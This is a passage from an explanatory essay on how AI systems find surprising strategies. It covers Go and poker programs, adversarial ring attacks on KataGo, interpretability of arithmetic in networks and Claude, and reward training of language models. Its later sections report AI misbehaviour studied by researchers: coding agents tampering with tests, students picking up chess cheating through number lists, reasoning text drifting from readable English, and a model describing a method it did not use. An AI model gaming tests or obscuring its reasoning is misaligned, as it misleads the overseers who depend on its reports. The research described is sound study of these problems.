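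How much AI changed the style of play depends on the measure. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. But he concentrated on the first two moves of each game, before most corner sequences develop.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at the first 200 moves instead. They measured tension, or how much the fates of different groups and disputed areas depend on one another. They had a Go program forecast who would control each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which forecasts changed together. Professional games after 2016 had more tension than earlier ones, closer to the level in games between programs. But the rise began around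 2008, eight years before the match in Seoul. They link it to earlier Go programs that used tree search, though the timing alone can't show that those programs caused it. Players also made more errors as unresolved fights accumulated.

### Teaching a program's ideas to grandmasters

Players learn from such programs mostly by studying their games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried instead to extract new ideas from inside a program. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Its network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. They looked for directions that distinguished the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose from sequences its search rejected.

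Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it, then testing that version on new positions. They discarded the 97.6% of concepts that did not help the weaker version enough. They then compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

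Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The numbers are small, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or easier puzzles. Still, the grandmasters could explain some of the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster had played the direct move, but after seeing the solution he agreed that the detour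 was clever, because it lured the pawn forward and weakened the opponent's position.

### The rings that KataGo misjudged

KataGo, a free program that David Wu created and trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, plays Go far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, which they call an adversary, to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than a copy of itself as in self-play, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights.

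When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few hopeless stones inside an opponent's area stop that area from counting as territory. The team prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program.

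The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. This weakness had nothing to do with passing. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring could no longer be saved.

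More search helped KataGo, but not enough to prevent losses. The table shows results against the version without the passing repair, with search measured in positions examined per move.

| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and it could need over an hour per move to search 10 million. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beat KataGo.

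People could also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used rings to beat several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

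### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring was forming. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version, even when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

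In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. In one, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups.

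| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

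In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the recapture would have repeated an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule prohibited.

The transformer result suggests the type of network was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never see a ring attack and so never learn to judge one. They did not test this explanation. Strong players of any kind would have little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

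The repairs did make attacks harder. Another adversary won 81% of its games against the version with nine rounds of defence when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training against any one fixed attack also took little compute, so training against enough attacks might eventually produce a program that resists new ones. But each repaired program had learned to resist only particular rings, whereas a beginner who hears about the trick can avoid all of them, because the differences between the rings hardly matter to a human player.

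### Huge bets and abandoned homelands

Some choices that look like blunders to experts turn out to be sound. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017, often bet far more than they considered normal. Noam Brown, one of its creators, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that with $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had avoided such large bets partly because they associated them with bad players.

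A little arithmetic shows why such a bet can work. Suppose the pot holds $100, a player bets *B* dollars, and the opponent has a hand that beats a bluff but loses to a real one. Calling costs *B* and can win 100 + *B*, so it breaks even when the chance of a bluff is

*B* ÷ (100 + 2*B*)

The right share of bluffs is 33% for a $100 bet and almost 50% for a $10,000 bet. A player who makes huge bets and bluffs nearly half the time leaves the opponent with no profitable response. Brown says that professionals with the second-best possible hand sometimes took five minutes to decide whether to call. Unlike AlphaGo, Libratus learned through counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy toward the choices that would have done better in earlier rounds of practice. It was not a neural network, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as one.

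Diplodocus, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players command European powers and may not talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland, the only place where it could build new units. It moved into territory that was easier to defend, later retook its homeland, and finished in a very strong position. As Germany, it built a navy and left its border with France weak. This usually worked, because most people playing France did not see a German fleet as a threat and did not attack. The same opening might do much worse against players who had learned to exploit it.

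Dharna and colleagues attribute both programs' choices to their objective, which is to maximize the average result, with no extra weight on avoiding disasters. AlphaGo's narrow wins also followed from its objective, though its play looked too cautious rather than too risky. People may reasonably want something else, such as steady results over a tournament. Zijlstra now gives up home territory more readily when he is under attack, and he thinks he could also improve his average by copying the German opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

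## How a neural network learned to add

A network that adds correctly can surprise people only by its method, because a sum has only one right answer. In Go or poker, the choice itself can also surprise them, because they don't know which move or bet is best. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how a small network adds, based on an analysis of its internal workings.

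The researchers trained the network on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. If a sum reaches 113, the count starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small model of the same general kind as today's language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing.

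After about 1,400 passes through its examples, the network had memorized their answers but still did badly on pairs it had never seen. Its accuracy on those pairs stayed low for thousands of passes, then rose to nearly 100% at around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The training program used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough. Memorizing thousands of answers takes larger weights than computing them all with one method. The network never generalized without weight decay or a similar pressure. It generalized right away when it was trained on at least 60% of the pairs.

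### Turning numbers into angles

The network turns each number into an angle, combines the angles, and turns the result back into a number. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which together give a point on a circle.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| 7 | 210° | −0.866 | −0.5 |

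Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 8 + 7 is 3 on a clock. The two angles add up to 450°, but a full turn of 360° doesn't change a cosine or a sine, so the method doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12.

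To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate. If *C* is the candidate's angle, the score is

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

In the example, this is just sin *C*, which is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock.

With 113 hours, neighbouring hours are 3.2° apart, so an answer off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency *k*, adding 1 to a number turns the angle by *k* × 360/113 degrees. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores from all five.

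| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−2.0** | **1.4** | **2.6** |

Frequency 14 barely distinguishes the right answer from one that is off by 8, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. Frequency 35 puts the same wrong answer on nearly the opposite side of the circle. Only the right answer gets the top score on every circle. If all five circles count equally, no wrong answer scores more than 2.6 out of 5.

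### How the researchers found and tested the method

Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The team then used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were more than negligible in the network's representations of the numbers, and its later parts made significant use of five of them. The formula for the score, summed over those five, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency.

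A formula can fit a network's behaviour without describing how the network produces it, so the team also made changes inside the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the error. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70%, which suggests they contributed mostly noise. When the team removed the ten signals that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

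Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. So even someone who understood the method perfectly could not have predicted which frequencies the next network would use.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could track how the method developed during training. They removed the five frequencies at each stage and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples. The damage grew steadily from about 1,400 passes to 9,400, so the network was already coming to rely on angles while its test results stayed flat. Those results improved suddenly only when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Someone who saw only test scores would have seen no progress for about 8,000 passes. The researchers could see it because they already understood the finished network,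 but they say they still had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named Nanda's method the "clock" and found networks that solve the same task with other methods, including one they called the "pizza". They also found networks that ran more than one method in parallel. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. For 8 and 7, the midpoint is at an angle of 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, which again points to 3 o'clock.

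The two methods are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formulas explain 81% of the variation in artificial data built to follow the pizza method, and that the pizza's formulas fit clock data equally well. A close fit is therefore good evidence that a network uses circles, but weaker evidence of how it combines them. A more useful way to distinguish the methods is to hold the difference between the two input numbers fixed and measure how much the right answer's score still varies. Zhong and colleagues got 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

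The circles seem to arise under more than one training method. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained a network on modular addition with a different procedure and also found wave-like weights.

### Two-digit sums in Claude

Large language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and they are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it in which 30 million "features" replaced some of the original units. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their findings by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

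For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths running in parallel. On the rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Parts of this resemble how people add. Many people know by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and shoppers estimate totals. But nothing in the two paths corresponds to the method children learn in school, which is to work through the columns from right to left and carry a 1.

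When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced how it had computed the answer in that same conversation and found the same rough and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever changes made its predictions more accurate. A model can therefore give a correct answer with a convincing, human-sounding explanation that leaves out the method it used, without any intention to mislead.

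The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises, including when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a citation. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This replacement is stronger evidence than the tracing alone because it changed the original model's output in the expected way.

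Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the examples they published were successes, and that even those explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Helices, digits and rules of thumb

Language models may also use circles to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number approximately as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. In the sum 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5, the last digit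 of 95.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. Using the model's full representation of the right number raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as division, so the models probably use more than a helix to represent numbers.

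These circles, unlike frequencies 14 and 35 in the modular network, correspond to properties people recognize, such as a number's last digit and whether it is even. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found an even more familiar arrangement in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with largely separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds. They gave a model 347 + 231, which equals 578, but replaced the activity in its ones group with activity from 261 + 512, which equals 773. The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Llama 3 reads a number such as 347 as a single symbol, so its input did not force it to separate the digits.

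This looks like column addition, except that the model works on all the columns at once and doesn't separate them perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, the swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The main experiments used only sums without a carry, which are the easiest to split into columns.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe what these models do. *All for One* (2025) summarizes an earlier study that found a collection of rules of thumb, each useful for a limited range of numbers, rather than a single algorithm. That study examined the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the clock. The two accounts may describe parts of the same mechanism, since a unit that follows a wave also responds to a limited pattern of numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) says the mechanisms are still debated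 and proposes that models represent carrying as a continuous quantity rather than a yes-or-no step. Researchers have explained the network for modular addition far more completely than any of these language models, but even that explanation took a lot of manual work, though the network was built for a single task.

### Intermediate steps in a shared workspace

More recent work has found a kind of organization that looks more like human thought. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, most brain processes run separately and unconsciously, but a few pieces of information enter a shared workspace, where many processes can use them and the person can report them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models.

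The Jacobian lens is a tool that estimates how much the activity at a given layer would raise the chance that the model produces each word, immediately or later, averaged over many contexts. It lists words the model is ready to use, including words that never appear in its output. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 near the end. A person would work through the same steps in the same order. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence after instructions to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

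Gurnee and colleagues also changed the contents of this workspace. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the workspace, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5, but swaps of small numbers worked poorly. The model may do some calculations with small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not capture how it represents them. The evidence from arithmetic is therefore weaker than the sequence of 21, 42 and 49 suggests.

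The resemblance to the brain is mostly functional. The brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word. While the work was still under way, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

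Much of what the models do bypasses the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, yet no count of characters appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared, and replacing it changed the answer, but the same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines. A similar division might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described another, although these experiments used a different model and did not examine that sum.

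## Language models: human text, then optimization for reward

Claude's account of how it adds came from human writing, although its method did not. Human writing also sets language models apart from most of the systems in the earlier cases. Thompson's circuit and AlphaGo Zero had no human examples to copy, whereas a language model starts by learning to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further on ratings of its answers and on tasks that a program can check. The first stage is a reason to expect human-like behaviour, but the second is the same kind of search for a high score that led to the boat's behaviour in the lagoon.

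### Learning to predict text

In the first stage, called pre-training, the model receives part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Gradient descent then reduces the error:

error = −log₂ (probability the model gave to the token that came next)

As with optimization in bits, each halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

The average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose 70% of writers continue "In the morning I drink" with "coffee" and 30% with "tea". A model that predicts those same percentages has an average error of 0.88 bits. A model that predicts 99% coffee and 1% tea has an average error of 2.0 bits, because its error is large whenever the writer chose tea. Pre-training therefore pushes a model to reproduce the whole range of what people write, including their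 mistakes.

Much of this text is about people with goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been through pre-training continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference.

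Learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human abilities. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the factors has to factor the product, which is much harder. Pre-training makes the output resemble human writing without requiring the computation behind it to resemble human thought.

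### Training for reward

A pre-trained model continues a question with whatever would probably come next in such a document, which may be an answer, more questions or an advertisement. Developers therefore train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, using the same kind of formula as the one for NetHack messages. This network then scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

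Software can often check results in mathematics and programming. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

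Training for reward can remove variety that training for prediction would preserve. If graders give "coffee" 1 point and "tea" 0.9, the model gets the highest average score by always answering "coffee", even if 30% of people would write "tea". If a bizarre answer gets 1.1 points, the model scores highest by always giving that answer, even if no person would.

### Simulated characters

One influential view is that a language model is a simulator and the speakers in its text are characters it simulates. The rule for producing the next token stays the same while the characters change with the prompt, much as the same laws of physics apply to animals with opposite goals. A model can write a villain's plans and then the villain's defeat, so it is a mistake to treat the villain's goals as the model's. But those goals are still useful for predicting what the villain does next.

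Marks and colleagues, in work published through Anthropic, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They propose that later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas (2022) and the pseudonymous janus (2022).

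This account predicts that training on an example of a question and an answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A person who used the old names might well have lived at that time. The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts prevented this, although the code in the answers stayed the same. A person who writes insecure code on request is following instructions and need not be malicious.

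A model can also learn about its character from descriptions. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin's answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Language models sometimes behave in ways that nobody seems to have trained for, and imitation of people explains this behaviour better than optimization for reward does. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's training that would directly reward expressions of emotion. The imitated character need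 not be human. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction already exists in models trained only on human text, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made models respond as if they were no longer AI assistants. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that under 1% of the features they examined were specific to the model after further training. But Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from human text may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be missing some new features.

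### Behaviour without a character

Language models make some mistakes that don't look human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. The comparison is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a defender can describe almost any inhuman behaviour as a failed attempt at a human one.

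They also report a test that counts against the simplest version of the simulator view. In a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user promised to flip a coin, then ask for help with a dice problem if it landed heads or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Since the model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's, a simulator should have assigned the two results about equal probability. Claude instead continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the pre-trained version typically gave each result about 50%. The test can't show whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

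People who suspect the second possibility sometimes picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, with the Assistant as its mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. In between, a system could behave in a way that none of its characters intends. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know and nobody asks Alice, so neither lies, but the system as a whole conceals what it knows.

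### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* relays Paul Christiano's account of an incident at OpenAI, where his team accidentally over-optimized a language model for a high score from a network that rated how positive a text sounded. The model ended up describing a wedding party in every story it was given to continue. It usually reached the wedding through a reasonable transition, but at least once it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. The account is second-hand, and the team tested only openings from a collection of fiction.

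Developers usually guard against such results by subtracting a penalty for departing from the pre-trained model's probabilities. If the penalty is β times a standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the probabilities that maximize the total are proportional to

old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1 story in 1,000 would normally end in a wedding, and that a wedding ending earns a reward of 1 while any other ending earns 0.5.

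| β | Share of stories that end in a wedding |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

With a strong penalty, the stories hardly change, but with a weak one, a modest difference in reward outweighs the rarity of such endings in human writing. The scoring network probably assigned weddings a higher probability of being positive than it did other happy events. The model still wrote recognizably human scenes, and weddings are happy, but no human author would put one in every story.

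*Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a model that OpenAI had trained too far on predicted human ratings of its summaries. Its summaries followed one crude template, with typing errors and apparently invented words such as "thoghtwise".

There is weaker evidence that ordinary training on ratings narrows a model's output in this way. Much of the essay's other evidence comes from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. The earlier model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The essay originally attributed the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a later correction says that OpenAI had not used that method on text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the results don't reproduce in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did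 train that way. It found more narrowing in text-davinci-002, which had learned from example answers. The weddings therefore show what can happen when reward training goes too far, but are weak evidence about models whose developers stopped before that point.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but properly formatted numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was "owl" about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

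*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a model in the Qwen family. A toy example shows why a shared base might matter. Teacher and student start as copies of a network with two weights, both 0. The network's liking for owls is *w*₂, and its answer to a question about numbers is *w*₁ + *w*₂. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *w*₂ to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student is trained only on that number answer. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, since each contributes equally to the answer, and stops when both are 0.5. The student now gives the teacher's number answer and has half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's weights had different roles, learning the number answer need not affect its liking for owls. Cloud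 and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for a single small training step, but real training takes many.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They trained each student on 10,000 lists and compared it with a control trained on lists from a teacher without special instructions. When they used politicians instead of animals, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students whose teachers were told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

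Much of the signal seems to be in how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which every number in the teacher's lists was replaced with a random draw that matched only how often each number came first in the originals. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual effect. But van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored only 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. A bias too slight to detect in one list could still add up over 10,000 lists, although the two experiments used different models.

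*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's experiments, preferences transferred best with an intermediate number of additional weights, and not at all when the whole network was trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student was trained with a standard instruction that began by telling it that it was Qwen. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the same instruction came before the question and in 13% when it didn't. Before training, the figure was 9%.

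Subliminal learning is hard to explain with the persona account. Asking what sort of character would continue a list with 412, 533 and 654 doesn't predict a love of owls. However, the student does acquire a preference that a person might have, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits tend to transfer together. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports transfer through ordinary English paraphrases rather than numbers, though it was strong for only two of the five animal preferences tested.

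More complex behaviour can also pass through unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with the names the teacher had learned, and for none with men's names. They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of the comparison teachers. All of these students used LoRA, so the results don't address the objection that the effect disappears when the whole network is trained.

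### Odd words in reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and developers read it to check for problems. Training that rewards only the final answer gives the model no direct incentive to keep the reasoning readable. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "marinade" in places where they made little sense in ordinary English.

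A few odd words don't amount to a private language, and they may just be habits that training failed to remove. But more training on final answers could make the reasoning steadily harder to follow. Marks and colleagues are unsure what their account predicts here. The reasoning should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thinking, but there is less reason to expect this if the model treats it as scratch work for producing the Assistant's answer.

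### Cheating on tests

Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet text has not eliminated the failures seen in earlier reward-trained agents, and that these failures can be worse in more capable models. A coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can fix the program or tamper with the tests, and what it learned from human code helps it do either.

Such cheating is now common enough to make models' abilities hard to measure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

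chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2.

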